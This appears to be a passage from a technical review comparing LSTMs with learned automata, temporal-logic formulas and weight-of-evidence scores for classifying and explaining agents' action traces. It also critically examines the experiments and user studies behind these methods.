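Besides Crystal Island, the datasets cover scripted agents in a strategy game (StarCraft), simulated household tasks (ALFRED), sensor readings from a person's home (MIT-AR), and system calls made by Android malware after two kinds of phone event (BootCompleted and BatteryLow). The table shows the percentage of complete traces that each method classified correctly, averaged over 30 runs.

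| Dataset | Traces | Average length | LSTM | DISC | DFA-FT | 1-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal Island | 893 | 52.9 | 87 | 78 | 46 | 69 |
| StarCraft | 3,872 | 14.8 | 44 | 43 | 38 | 29 |
| ALFRED | 2,520 | 7.5 | 99 | 99 | 94 | 83 |
| MIT-AR | 283 | 9.3 | 56 | 57 | 36 | 66 |
| BootCompleted | 477 | 206.0 | 65 | 59 | 69 | 46 |
| BatteryLow | 283 | 216.2 | 70 | 60 | 73 | 35 |

DFA-FT also learns automata, but it fits the training traces as closely as it can. The 1-gram method ignores order and looks only at how often each class produces each action. (Two other methods, a hidden Markov model and a version that looks at pairs of actions, never came first.)

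The LSTM outperforms DISC only on the three datasets with long traces. On the other three, replacing the LSTM with DISC would lower the score by at most one point.

On the home sensor data, the 1-gram method beat both the LSTM and DISC by about ten points. With 14 activities and 283 traces, the dataset has only about 20 examples per activity, which may be too few to learn anything useful about the order of events. DISC's automata for this dataset average three states and fewer than two transitions that change the state, so each one does little more than detect one or two sensor events.

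On the malware data, DFA-FT was more accurate than every other method, including the LSTM, but its automata were too large to read. They averaged more than 320 states, compared with 9 or 10 for DISC. Shvo and colleagues suggest that automata naturally suit some real tasks. But DFA-FT's automata are close to lists of memorised trace openings, so the result may only mean that malware from the same family tends to begin in the same way.

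Several of the scores are low. The best method identified the StarCraft agent 44 per cent of the time. That is well above the 9 per cent expected from guessing among 11 types, but most explanations of its answers would explain mistakes.

Different settings could also change the results. The LSTMs were small, with two layers of 25 or 50 units, and training them to answer after every action may have lowered their accuracy on complete traces. DISC's automata could each have at most 5 states for Crystal Island and the home sensors, and 10 for the rest.

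Shvo and colleagues also tested early answers on three of the datasets, where the reward for a correct answer fell from 1 to 0 over 40 actions. The LSTM earned slightly more on each, for example 0.855 against 0.840 on ALFRED. Both methods could use their confidence at later steps to choose when to answer, but a classifier in use wouldn't have that information.

### Reading, checking and editing an automaton

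*Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues, 2016) gives four reasons why people consider automata readable. People can draw them as graphs, check each step by hand, generate example traces from them, and analyse them with a well-developed theory. The paper adds that interpretation depends on what the user needs it for.

A small automaton can still have a complicated description. Shvo and colleagues' English translation of the automaton for office agents getting coffee is over 40 words long and includes a repeated loop through the hallways. This automaton recognises the goal only when the agent reaches the coffee, so for the agents in the example, "the agent has reached the coffee" could replace the longer description. A whole classifier is also larger than any one diagram. The StarCraft classifier has 11 automata with about 37 state-changing entries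 each, or roughly 400 in total.

Automata have their clearest advantage over LSTMs when a researcher wants to check a property, such as whether a classifier ever accepts an agent that opens a door before it has a key. If the classifier is an automaton, a program can build a second automaton that accepts exactly the traces in which this happens and run the two side by side. If they can never both be in an accepting state, the classifier rejects all such agents, however long the trace. If they can, the path to that point is an example of the fault. One property of a StarCraft automaton is that it accepts every trace beginning with an action labelled "harvest produce", whatever the agent does next. To check a property of an LSTM, a researcher would usually have to test samples of traces.

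Running two automata side by side is also a way to edit a classifier. Suppose someone decides that an agent should count as careful only if it opens a door at some point. A two-state automaton can check this, and combining it with the three-state one gives six pairs of states, of which four can occur:

| Pair of states | Accepting? |
|---|---|
| No key yet, no door opened | No |
| Has key, no door opened | No |
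| Has key, door opened | Yes |
| Rule broken, door opened | No |

This combination, called the product, accepts a trace only if both automata do. The edit is exact, but it can only make the classifier stricter, and Shvo and colleagues warn that the edited classifier may reject training traces that belong to the class. The edit would also change how often the automaton accepts traces, so the factors in Bayes' rule would have to be estimated again.

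### Working out a counterfactual

For a rejected trace, DISC looks for the accepted trace at the smallest edit distance. It uses an algorithm that Wagner published in 1974, which goes through the trace one action at a time. For each state, the algorithm finds the smallest number of edits that would put the automaton there. For d, k, the numbers are:

| Actions processed | No key yet | Has key | Rule broken |
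|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| d, k | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, inserting a key leads to "has key" and inserting a door leads to "rule broken". Each takes one edit. In the middle row, the door breaks the rule without any edits, and avoiding this takes one edit. In the last row, the accepting state that takes the fewest edits to reach is "has key", which takes one.

Tracing the edits back gives the three counterfactuals described earlier (deleting the door, putting a key in front of it, or replacing it with a step) and a fourth, replacing it with a key. Putting a key in front is probably the most helpful, because only it keeps everything the agent did and adds what was missing, but the algorithm penalises all four equally and so does not favour it. A researcher could change that by penalising deletions and substitutions more than insertions.

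Some of DISC's counterfactuals make sense to someone who knows the setting. For one Crystal Island player, the automaton for talking to Ford would have accepted the trace if the player had gone to the sitting area after the hall.

A counterfactual of this kind applies to one automaton and may not change the classifier's answer. In the example with three classes, suppose the "careful" automaton accepts a trace and the "careless" one rejects it. An edit that made the "careless" automaton accept the trace would raise its weight to 4, but "careful" would still win with 9 if its own vote stayed the same. To explain the classifier's answer, the search would have to continue until the combined label changed.

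### Limits of small automata

An automaton can count only as far as its number of states allows, so DISC with ten states could track fewer than ten borrowed tools. Shvo and colleagues also report that DISC performs poorly on tasks that need a large memory, and it accepts only symbols as input, not measurements such as speed.

The integer program also grows quickly. It has a constraint for every node and every pair of states, which comes to several million for the larger malware set. With enough time the solver would find the best automaton, but it had 15 minutes for each one and may have stopped before finding it. This could partly explain DISC's lower scores on the malware.

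*DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) avoids the solver by training a network that turns into an automaton. Its hidden state is a list of probabilities, one for each state of the automaton, and each action updates them through a table of transition probabilities. During training, a falling temperature pushes the table's entries towards 0 or 1, so the trained network is itself a DFA.

One study compared DeepDFA with LSTMs and GRUs on randomly generated automata with 10 to 30 states. For the larger automata with three symbols, the LSTMs and GRUs fitted the training strings almost perfectly but scored only about 60 to 70 per cent on strings twice as long as any in training. DeepDFA scored at least 99.9 per cent on strings three times as long as any in training, averaged over the best five of ten runs. An exact solver matched DeepDFA up to 20 states but ran out of memory at 30. The solver also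 failed on every random automaton when 1 per cent of the labels were wrong.

This test favours automata because an automaton produced the labels, and the behaviour of people and malware may not follow such a rule. The test still suggests that an LSTM that scores well on trace lengths seen in training may not do so on longer traces, a possibility the DISC experiments didn't examine.

Automata do suit some recorded behaviour. *Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns automata by trial and error. The method reached 90 to 95 per cent accuracy on recorded Bluetooth traffic, but Bluetooth devices follow a written protocol, so their behaviour is more regular than most.

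### Agents run by language models

The newest comparison, *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), uses traces of language-model agents. It compares automata built from these traces with LSTMs trained on the same task, which is to predict the agent's next action rather than its goal or type. The results are percentages of correct predictions on four datasets, one from an agent that fixes software and three from customer service agents.

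| Dataset | Kinds of action | Automaton | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (software) | 24 | 65.7 | 85.0 |
| tau2-bench airline | 17 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
| tau2-bench retail | 18 | 72.6 | 80.7 |
| tau2-bench telecom | 42 | 61.8 | 81.2 |

The LSTM is clearly better on all four datasets. On a fifth, SWE-smith, Cho and colleagues report 100 per cent for the automaton and 85.8 per cent for the LSTM. But they also report that the previous action leaves considerable uncertainty about the next one in this dataset. The automaton predicts from the previous action alone, so this finding and the automaton's 100 per cent score can't both be right.

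That design also explains much of the LSTM's lead. The automaton has a starting state and one state for each kind of action, and after each action it moves to the state for that action. In the key-and-door example, it would be in the same state after k, s as after s, so it would lose the information about the key after one step. The comparison therefore shows that agents' next actions depend on more than their last one, but not how well an automaton with a better memory would do.

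Cho and colleagues also combined the automaton's state with the last seven actions in a simple statistical model, and they state that the LSTM's prediction error is within 0.05 bits of this model's on nearly every dataset. For SWE-agent, their own figures are 0.507 bits for the LSTM and 0.686 for the combined model, a gap of 0.18 in the LSTM's favour. (They measured the two errors on different splits of the data, so the gap is approximate.)

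They did test one kind of classification, predicting whether a run would fail. Their measure is the chance that a classifier ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. A network with gated recurrent units scored higher on all seven datasets when its inputs came from the automaton, for example 0.789 instead of 0.698 on the retail tasks. However, the automaton-based inputs included message lengths and error rates in each state, while the other inputs were only summaries of which actions occurred. The gain may come from this extra information rather than from the automaton.

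### Replacing the LSTM or explaining it

DISC learned its automata from the true labels and never used the LSTM's predictions. The automata are therefore replacements for the LSTM, and similar accuracy doesn't make them explanations of it. Umili and Capobianco make the same distinction between learning an automaton from data and extracting one to explain a network.

Shvo and colleagues don't report how often DISC and the LSTM gave the same answer, but the two classifiers' accuracies limit how often they could have agreed. On Crystal Island, both must have been right on at least 65 per cent of traces, and they can't have agreed on more than 91 per cent. On ALFRED, they must have agreed on at least 98 per cent. On StarCraft, where their accuracies differ by one point, they could have agreed on anywhere from none of the traces to 99 per cent.

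This may not matter to someone choosing a classifier. If DISC is about as accurate as an LSTM, they can use DISC and have no LSTM to explain. It matters more to a bank that already relies on a recurrent network, because an automaton trained on the same customers may flag different people than the network does.

DISC could be used to explain an LSTM by replacing the labels on the training traces with the LSTM's predictions. The automata would then be surrogates for the LSTM, and a researcher could measure their fidelity on new traces. Unlike running L* on the network, this would need only recorded traces. Shvo and colleagues didn't try it. The penalty on state changes, which helps keep DISC from fitting mislabelled traces, would probably also keep it from reproducing the LSTM's rarer mistakes.

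## Demonstrations of logical formulas and rules that describe an agent's policy

A short temporal-logic formula can replace a recurrent classifier, just as a small automaton can. If a formula is true of one agent's traces and false of other agents' traces, a program can recognise the agent by checking the formula. The formula also describes part of the agent's policy. For example, "not d until k" separates careful agents from careless ones, but it does not specify whether a careful agent goes straight for the key or wanders around first.

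A formula chosen to separate agents also omits whatever they have in common. If every agent in the data eventually opens a door, "eventually d" may be the most important fact about the careful agent's goal, but it does not help distinguish that agent from the others.

### The smallest formula that fits

Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, described a way to find the smallest formula that is true of all the positive examples and false of all the negative ones. The size of a formula is the number of different subformulas in it, so s U k has size 3 (s, k and the whole formula). Their program checks whether any formula of size 1 fits, then size 2, and so on. It turns each check into constraints for a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy them all.

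In the DISC example, the traces (k, d) and (s, k) are careful, and (d, k) and (s, d) are careless. No formula of size 1 or 2 fits these four traces, but s U k does. It means the agent only takes steps until it picks up the key. Because there are only three possible actions, this formula is equivalent to ¬d U k, the slightly too strong version of the rule. Adding a careful trace without a key, such as (s, s), would rule it out. The method can also use the weak until operator, and the correct rule, s W k, is the same size and fits all five traces.

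Without a limit on size, finding a formula is easy but pointless, because a program can just list the differences between the positive and negative examples. Even with a limit, several formulas may tie for the smallest. Neider and Gavran's program does not rank equally small formulas, but it can produce others on request, which at least shows the user that the data support several descriptions. For hundreds of examples, Neider and Gavran learn formulas from subsets of the traces and combine them in a decision tree, which may not give the smallest formula.

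Their method also requires a perfect fit, so one mislabelled trace can change the learned formula or make it much longer. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) uses MaxSAT instead, which allows a formula to misclassify some traces with a penalty. Camacho and McIlraith (2019) also learned formulas by symbolic search, while Kim, Muise and colleagues (2019) used Bayesian inference to find formulas that explain how two sets of traces differ.

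### A formula about every spanner

These formulas are built from fixed facts, such as "the agent carries spanner A". They don't apply to a new problem that has different spanners, or more of them. Lequen (2026), in *Learning Interpretable Classifiers for PDDL Planning*, gets round this with first-order temporal logic, in which a formula can refer to "every spanner" or "some tray" without naming one. (PDDL is the standard language for describing planning problems.)

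One of Lequen's test domains is Spanner. An operator walks from a shed to a gate, where some nuts need tightening. Spanners lie along the way, each works only once, and the operator can't turn back. Lequen wrote three agents for this domain. ALL picks up every spanner, SME picks up exactly as many as there are nuts, and SGL picks up one and hurries to the gate. Within a few seconds, the program found a formula that recognises ALL:

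∀x ∈ Spanner: F carried(x)

The symbol ∀ means "for every", so the formula means "every spanner is eventually carried". Suppose there are two spanners, A and B, and one nut.

| State | ALL carries | SME carries |
|---|---|---|
| At the shed | Nothing | Nothing |
| Where spanner A was | A | A |
| Where spanner B was | A and B | A |
| At the gate | A and B | A |

A program checks the formula by substituting each spanner for x and testing whether "eventually carried" is true at the first state. In ALL's trace it is true of both spanners, because the operator carries A from the second state on and B from the third, so the formula is true. In SME's trace it is true of A but not of B, so the formula is false. The check also shows that the trace is rejected because the agent never picked up B.

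With ten spanners, the program checks the same formula ten times, whereas GRNet would need retraining for new objects. But checking the formula requires a record of the full state after each action, including what the operator is carrying, not just the names of the actions.

If there are exactly as many nuts as spanners, SME picks up every spanner too. The formula then accepts SME, and a recurrent network would probably do no better, because the two agents could produce identical traces.

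Lequen's program found two other formulas that recognise ALL perfectly. One requires that the operator eventually carries each spanner and keeps it until the end, and the other requires that each spanner leaves its starting place. The three formulas are equivalent as long as spanners move only when the operator picks them up and the operator never puts one down. If another agent could move spanners, the formulas would give different answers, and the original traces would not show which one described ALL best.

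### Filling in the blanks

Lequen's program doesn't search all formulas at once. It goes through the possible outlines one by one, and each outline fixes three things:

- the shape of the formula, which is a tree with blanks for logical connectors (such as "and" or "eventually"), predicates (such as "carried") and variables
- the quantifiers, with every "for every" placed before any "there is some"
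- the type of object each quantifier covers, such as spanners or locations.

For "every spanner is eventually carried", the outline is "for every spanner x", followed by a blank connector and a blank predicate. A MaxSAT solver fills in the blanks. It must satisfy all the hard constraints while keeping the total weight of broken soft constraints as low as possible.

Some hard constraints keep the formula well formed, for instance by putting exactly one connector in each connector blank. Others make its truth value correct. If a blank contains "eventually", for example, that part of the formula must be true at a state exactly when the part below it is true at that state or a later one. The soft constraints raise the solver's score when the formula is true of the chosen agent's traces and lower it when the formula is true of other agents' traces. The researcher sets how much each trace counts.

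The solver needs a truth value for each part of the formula, at each state of each trace, for each way of assigning objects to the variables. With nine traces of 12 states, each part needs 1,080 values if the formula has one variable with ten possible objects, and 10,800 if it has two such variables.

To keep the numbers down, Lequen splits any predicate that links three objects into three that each link two. This loses some information. The split facts might show that a cook used a certain knife, that the cook made a certain sandwich, and that someone used the knife on the sandwich, but not that all this happened on one occasion.

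### Why learning these formulas is hard

Lequen proves that the learning problem is NP-hard by showing that any method for solving it would also solve Set Cover, the problem of deciding whether k of the available sets together include every element. Suppose the elements are 1 to 4, the sets are S1 = {1, 2}, S2 = {2, 3} and S3 = {3, 4}, and k is 2. The answer is yes, because S1 and S3 together include all four elements.

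This becomes a learning problem with one positive trace for each element and one negative trace. Each positive trace has a single state, which lists the sets that contain the element. For element 2, it lists S1 and S2. The negative trace lists none of the three sets. Each set has its own type, so a formula needs a separate quantifier for each set it mentions, and it may have at most k quantifiers.

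The formula "S1 is listed or S3 is listed" uses two quantifiers, is true of all four positive traces and is false of the negative one. If k were 1, a formula could use only one set. A formula that used S1, for example, could not distinguish elements 3 and 4 from the negative trace. A perfect formula therefore exists exactly when k sets are enough.

Every trace in this proof has only one state, so the difficulty comes from choosing which objects to mention rather than from how states change over time. But Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021) found in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* that learning formulas without quantifiers is also NP-complete. Neither result rules out fast learning of very short formulas, which are the ones people want to read.

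### Sandwiches for 20 test problems

For each domain, Lequen generated 23 problems and had three scripted agents solve all of them, which gave one trace per agent for each problem. The program learned from the traces for one, two or three small problems, so it had at most nine training traces. The other 20 problems provided 60 test traces.

Lequen gives detailed results for Childsnack, in which an agent makes sandwiches in a kitchen, puts them on trays and serves them to children, some of whom can't eat gluten. Agent GS serves each sandwich as soon as it is made. The other two agents make all the sandwiches before serving any, and differ in whether they make the gluten-free ones first (NGF) or last (NGL). These results for GS show the accuracy of the best formula and the run times for learning from one problem and from three.

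| Connectors | Quantifiers | Accuracy | Formulas found | Run time, one problem | Run time, three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 22 | 8 seconds | 1 minute |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 110–123 | 5 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 92 | 35 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 3 | 2 | 100% | 624–671 | 20 minutes | 3 hours 35 minutes |

The accuracies for NGF and NGL were also either 67 or 100 per cent. Only 20 of the 60 test traces come from the agent in question, so a formula would score 67 per cent if it rejected every trace, or if it accepted all the traces from that agent and one other agent. A score of 67 per cent therefore means that the program hadn't found a useful formula.

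Reaching 100 per cent from three traces is impressive next to GRNet's 55,000 training examples, but the tasks are very different. Lequen's agents follow simple scripts, and the predicates already describe what the scripts refer to, such as whether a sandwich is on a tray. A short, accurate formula was therefore likely to exist for these agents, but there may not be one for people or trained agents.

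The scores are also for the formula that did best on the test traces. A user with 600 formulas and no test traces would have to choose one another way, and Lequen doesn't report how well a formula chosen from the training traces alone would do. More training data didn't always help. For NGF, with three connectors and two quantifiers, the best accuracy fell from 100 per cent after learning from one or two problems to 67 per cent after three.

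Lequen writes that LSTMs have given promising results but that the reasons for their decisions are rarely clear. The paper's experiments don't include an LSTM, so they don't show whether formulas or recurrent networks recognise these agents better. The closest evidence is the comparison between LSTMs and DISC, but that comparison used different data and tested readable automata rather than formulas.

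### Comparing an agent with a random one

The choice of negative traces affects what a formula describes. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) compared each of their agents with one that acts at random. The agents fought battles in StarCraft II, where the main aim was to destroy an enemy command centre. One followed six rules the researchers had written, and another had learned by reinforcement learning.

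One method for explaining StarCraft agents first sorts each agent's traces into clusters of similar behaviour. For each cluster, it then fills in two templates, "in this situation, the agent does this" and "the agent does this until it achieves that". It doesn't search for the smallest formula that fits, because many conditions in StarCraft never change and the smallest formulas were always trivial as a result. The formulas can also allow exceptions. For example, if an agent attacks 95 per cent of the time, "always attack" is false, but "attack in at least 90 per cent of steps" is true.

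If a formula is true of a share p of the agent's traces and a share q of the random agent's, its score is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

as long as p is at least q. A formula that is true of all the agent's traces and half of the random ones scores ln 2, or about 0.69. One that is true of half of both scores 0.

To check faithfulness, Sequeira and colleagues compared the formulas with the rules they had written for the agent. One rule tells the agent to attack the command centre with aircraft alone if it has any. In one cluster, the formulas showed aircraft attacking the command centre in every trace while the ground units did nothing, which fits the rule. This check is better than asking whether a description sounds right, but the researchers compared the formulas and rules by reading them and did not compute a score. They had also chosen the features partly with these rules in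 mind, which made a match more likely. For the agent that had learned its own policy, they could only compare the formulas with replays.

A formula can score highly without describing typical behaviour. One formula for the rule-following agent, about attacking the command centre when its army is stronger, is true of only 2 per cent of the traces in its cluster. It scores highly because the random agent almost never did the same. It may also be hard to tell two competent agents apart by their formulas, because both the rule-following agent and the trained one had a cluster in which they captured a building that supplies aircraft and then attacked the command centre from the air.

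### From a decision tree to a sentence

A description can also cover a single action. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a decision tree to imitate an agent's policy. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether a room contains rubble, and ends with an action. To explain an action, their program gives a language model the questions and answers that led to it, and the model puts them into a sentence.

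This method can fail if the tree doesn't match the agent or the sentence doesn't match the tree. An earlier paper, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), allows for the first problem by describing the tree's rules as ones the agent "may have reasoned with". The main results of both papers are about the sentences and don't include how often the tree chose the same action as the agent.

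The researchers checked the sentences by hand against strategies they already knew. In a simulated rescue, one agent explored every room before clearing any rubble. They tested 20 situations in which an agent that cleared rubble straight away would have made the same move. Given the path through the tree, the language model named the right strategy 90 per cent of the time. Given a sample of the agent's past actions instead, or no information about its behaviour, it was never right, because it treated clearing rubble at once as what any sensible agent would do.

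They also asked the language model to predict the agent's next action, but this was an unreliable check of whether it had identified the agent's strategy. When given a sample of past actions from an agent that moved along a fixed route, the model predicted 65 per cent of next actions correctly but never gave the right reason for them. When given the path through the tree, it identified the strategy 80 per cent of the time but predicted only 40 per cent of next actions correctly.

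The path also made false details less common. Between 0 and 15 per cent of the explanations based on it contained them, depending on the situation, compared with 12 to 60 per cent when the language model had no information about the agent's behaviour. In a study with 40 people, false details made no significant difference to which explanations participants preferred, so their preferences can't be used to test whether an explanation is faithful.

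### Summaries in plain text

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, a system that describes an agent's policy in prose rather than as a tree or a formula. It turns each step of the agent's traces into text, such as "facing a locked door", and prompts a language model to summarise the agent's overall behaviour. It generates several summaries, uses a program that compares meanings to measure how far each is from the average, and picks one that is neither unusually close nor unusually far.

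To check SySLLM's summaries, six graduate students watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own. The researchers split all the summaries into single claims and matched them by hand, with half a point for a partial match. On average, SySLLM covered 84 per cent of the students' claims, and the students supported 84 per cent of SySLLM's. Every student rejected one of its claims, that the agent "frequently checks for walls".

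This measures agreement with observers rather than with the policy. The language model and the students could both see a purpose in behaviour that has none. Admoni and colleagues also compare some claims with performance figures, but these can be weak support. They cite one agent's 93 per cent success rate alongside the claim that it turns towards the nearest key or door, but an agent could succeed as often by searching in a fixed order. Counting how often the agent turned towards the nearest key or door would test the claim directly.

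A temporal-logic formula makes this kind of test easy, because a program can check it against every trace. But someone first has to define the facts the formula refers to, and there is no standard list for agents run by language models. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a taxonomy with ten main actions, such as planning, retrieving and evaluating, and uses language models to label traces with them. Two of the researchers labelled 20 sentences separately and agreed closely on the main action (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Labels like these could supply these facts, though any labelling errors would carry over into the formula.

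### When a description of the agent is enough

When an accurate description of an agent is itself the classifier that recognises it, the classifier needs no separate explanation. For example, if the spanner formula rejects a trace because the operator never picked up B, that fully explains the decision. It does not explain why the program chose this formula over the others that fit, but that is a question about how the formula was learned.

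The argument fails if an LSTM makes the decision. Suppose someone trains an LSTM to recognise ALL. Picking up every spanner takes extra actions, so ALL's traces will tend to be the longest, and the LSTM could learn to rely on length alone. It would then be likely to mistake SME for ALL on a problem with many nuts, where SME needs many spanners and leaves a long trace. The formula "Every spanner is eventually carried" would still be true of ALL and would correctly reject SME, but it would not explain the LSTM's mistake.

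As with DISC, Lequen's program could learn a formula from the LSTM's answers, and that formula could serve as a surrogate for the LSTM. The researcher sets how much each trace counts, so he or she could make the LSTM's mistakes count for more than its correct answers, and the solver would be less likely to treat those mistakes as noise. Lequen didn't try this.

Even a formula that makes the decision itself may explain that decision better than it describes the agent. One formula for GS in Childsnack requires a tray to eventually return to the kitchen after leaving it. This formula classified all 60 test traces correctly. But GS is scripted to serve each sandwich as soon as it is ready, and it brings a tray back only when it runs out of trays. The smallest training problem had a tray for every child, so GS never had to bring one back. The formula therefore rejected GS's trace, although GS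 was following the same policy.

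## Studies of whether people can use the explanations

An explanation can be faithful to a classifier and still not help the reader. Researchers have tested few of the methods described so far on people. The most thorough tests evaluated a scoring method for goal recognition, but they used a planning-based recogniser, not a recurrent network. In other experiments, people read temporal logic less well than the phrase "readable by design" implies.

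### Weight of evidence

The statistician I. J. Good used the term "weight of evidence" for how strongly a piece of evidence e favours one hypothesis, h, over another, h′:

woe = ln [ P(e | h) / P(e | h′) ]

Here P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if h is true. The weight is zero if the evidence is equally likely whether or not h is true, and positive if the evidence favours h. Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, proposed using this weight to explain the predictions of machine-learning models, because it fits the way people explain things to each other.

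Alshehri, Miller and Vered (2023), in *Explainable Goal Recognition*, applied the idea to action traces. If g is the goal that the recogniser predicted and g′ is an alternative, the score of action i is

score(i) = ln [ P(g | actions 1 to i) / P(g′ | actions 1 to i) ]

The answer to "why g?" is the action with the highest score, and the answer to "why not g′?" is the action with the lowest score. For the second question, a planner also computes what the agent would have done at that point if its goal had been g′.

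This formula uses posterior odds, the odds of the two goals after the action, whereas Good's uses a likelihood ratio. The two are equal only if the goals were equally likely just before the action. Alshehri and colleagues assume that the goals are equally likely at the start, which guarantees equality only for the first action. After that, the score is the total weight of all the actions so far.

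Suppose an agent in an office building wants either coffee or the exit, and the two goals are equally likely at first. The probabilities in the second and third columns take the earlier actions into account.

| Action | Probability if coffee | Probability if exit | Good's weight for coffee | Chance of coffee afterwards | Posterior-odds score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 75% | 1.10 |
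| Passes the lifts | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 86% | 1.79 |
| Turns back | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.69 | 75% | 1.10 |

By Good's measure, turning left is the strongest evidence for coffee, but passing the lifts gets the highest score. Turning back is evidence for the exit, yet it scores 1.10 in favour of coffee because of the two actions before it.

The same thing happens in the researchers' own example, in which an agent crosses a grid with three possible goals. When the predicted goal is compared with one of the others, the fifth to eighth moves score 0.28, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.85, so the explanation names the eighth. But the score rises by 0.28, 0.23, 0.18 and 0.16 at these moves, so the strongest evidence was the fifth move, which took the agent past the turning to the other goal. If an agent heads steadily for its goal, the formula will always select the agent's latest action as the explanation.

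### Would it work on an LSTM?

These studies used Mirroring, a recogniser that relies on a planner. For each goal, it compares the best plan from the start with the best plan that includes the observed actions, and it gives a higher probability to goals whose two plans match well. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024) says that its method would work with any recogniser that supplies a probability for each goal.

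An LSTM with a softmax layer can do this if it outputs probabilities after every action. GRNet scores facts instead of goals, so a researcher would first have to turn its totals into probabilities. The change in the log odds at each action would be a better score than the log odds themselves. In Borrajo and colleagues' block task, one word was the goal 80 per cent of the time. If a network always gave that word a probability of 80 per cent, whatever the trace, no action would affect its output. Every action would still have a posterior-odds score of ln 4, or about 1.39, whereas the change in the log odds would be zero.

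The hand-built careful-agent network also shows the difference. On the sequence d, k (door, then key), the log odds of "careful" start at 4, fall to about −3.6 at the door and stay there at the key. The change in log odds is therefore about −7.6 for the door and 0 for the key, whereas the posterior-odds formula gives −3.6 for both.

Used this way, weight of evidence is the prefix test on a logarithmic scale, so it also gives the key no credit on k, d. The answers to "why not?" also need a planner and a model of the domain, which a recurrent classifier doesn't have. Even with a planner, they would describe what an agent with another goal would have done, and the LSTM might not change its output if the agent did that.

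### Sokoban players and their boxes

The first of the three user studies tested whether the method picks the same actions as people. Three graduate students watched 15 unfinished games of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes to storage places. They saw which goal the recogniser had predicted and marked the one or two actions that best explained the prediction. The method's choices fully matched theirs in 11 of the 15 games (73 per cent) for "why?", in 14 for "why not?", and in 11 for what the player would have done with a different goal. With only 15 games, 73 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 48 to 89 per cent.

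In one of the mismatches, the method chose the eighth and last action, while the students chose the second and the seventh. The method's full ranking for that game was in reverse order, from the eighth action to the second. The students later preferred the method's explanations to their own in the games where they had disagreed with it, but these were the same three people. The study didn't compare the method with a rule that always names the latest action, which would show whether the scores add anything.

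The idea of naming a single action came from earlier work. Alshehri and colleagues had analysed 828 explanations from 36 people who guessed Sokoban players' goals, as well as expert commentary on StarCraft matches. People often pointed to a deciding action, but even more often they mentioned what the player would probably do next, which the method's answers to "why?" leave out.

In the second study, 65 people watched six short Sokoban clips, saw the recogniser's output and predicted the player's goal. The 32 who also received explanations scored higher (p = 0.03). The researchers don't report an effect size, but with groups of this size, that p-value implies a difference of about half a standard deviation. The explanations also significantly raised people's ratings of the recogniser's reliability and safety, but not their ratings of its predictability or their confidence in it.

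The higher scores may reflect greater trust in the recogniser rather than better understanding of it. Both groups saw its answer before giving their own, so anyone who trusted it more could score higher by copying it. Asking people to predict the recogniser's output on a new game would test understanding better.

### Suspicious vessels

In the third study, 280 participants each considered eight scenarios involving vessels that might be fishing illegally. They estimated which of three ports the vessel was heading for and judged whether the Coast Guard should intercept it. One group had no help, the second saw the recogniser's output, the third also saw weight-of-evidence explanations, and the fourth saw all of this plus the counterfactual actions.

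The researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a person's probabilities and the truth, so lower scores are better. For example, someone who gives the three ports 70, 20 and 10 per cent scores 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14 if the first is correct.

People with the full explanations did better on the ports than people with only the recogniser's output (p < 0.001). But people with only the output did worse than people with no help (p = 0.002), and the full explanations were not significantly better than no help (p = 0.1). The explanations seem mainly to have offset the harm of showing people the output. The four groups did not differ detectably on whether to send the Coast Guard, the decision that actually concerned illegal fishing (p = 0.98). The explanations made people slower.

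The counterfactual actions seem to have been the useful part of the explanations. When the explanation gave only the weight of evidence, people accepted more of the recogniser's wrong predictions than they did with no explanation (p = 0.02). They accepted fewer when the counterfactuals were added (p = 0.03).

The paper gives only the effect sizes that the researchers assumed when choosing their sample sizes. The test statistic for the ports implies that the type of help accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in ranked scores if the test counted each person once, but only about 2 per cent if it counted each person's eight answers separately. The confidence intervals in a related analysis are consistent with counting answers separately. If the main test also counted them separately, its p-values are probably too low, because one person's answers aren't independent.

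### How people misread temporal logic

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested people who had already studied or used linear temporal logic. They drew their questions from a first round with 90 students, then asked three more groups to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
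|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23 | 47 |
| 29 researchers | 15 | 28 |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24 | 47 |

The first column matters more for explanations, because the user only has to read the formula. Even so, trained readers got about one in five short formulas wrong.

The students' most common misreading was to treat "until" as "weak until". Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 did this when translating into English. The formula ¬d U k requires the agent to pick up the key at some point, while ¬d W k doesn't. Readers could easily make the same error with s U k, the smallest formula for the four DISC example traces.

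People also commonly mistook a statement about the first moment for a statement about every moment. For example, "if k, then next d" on its own applies only if the agent's first action is to pick up the key, but a reader may think it means that the agent opens a door every time it has picked up a key.

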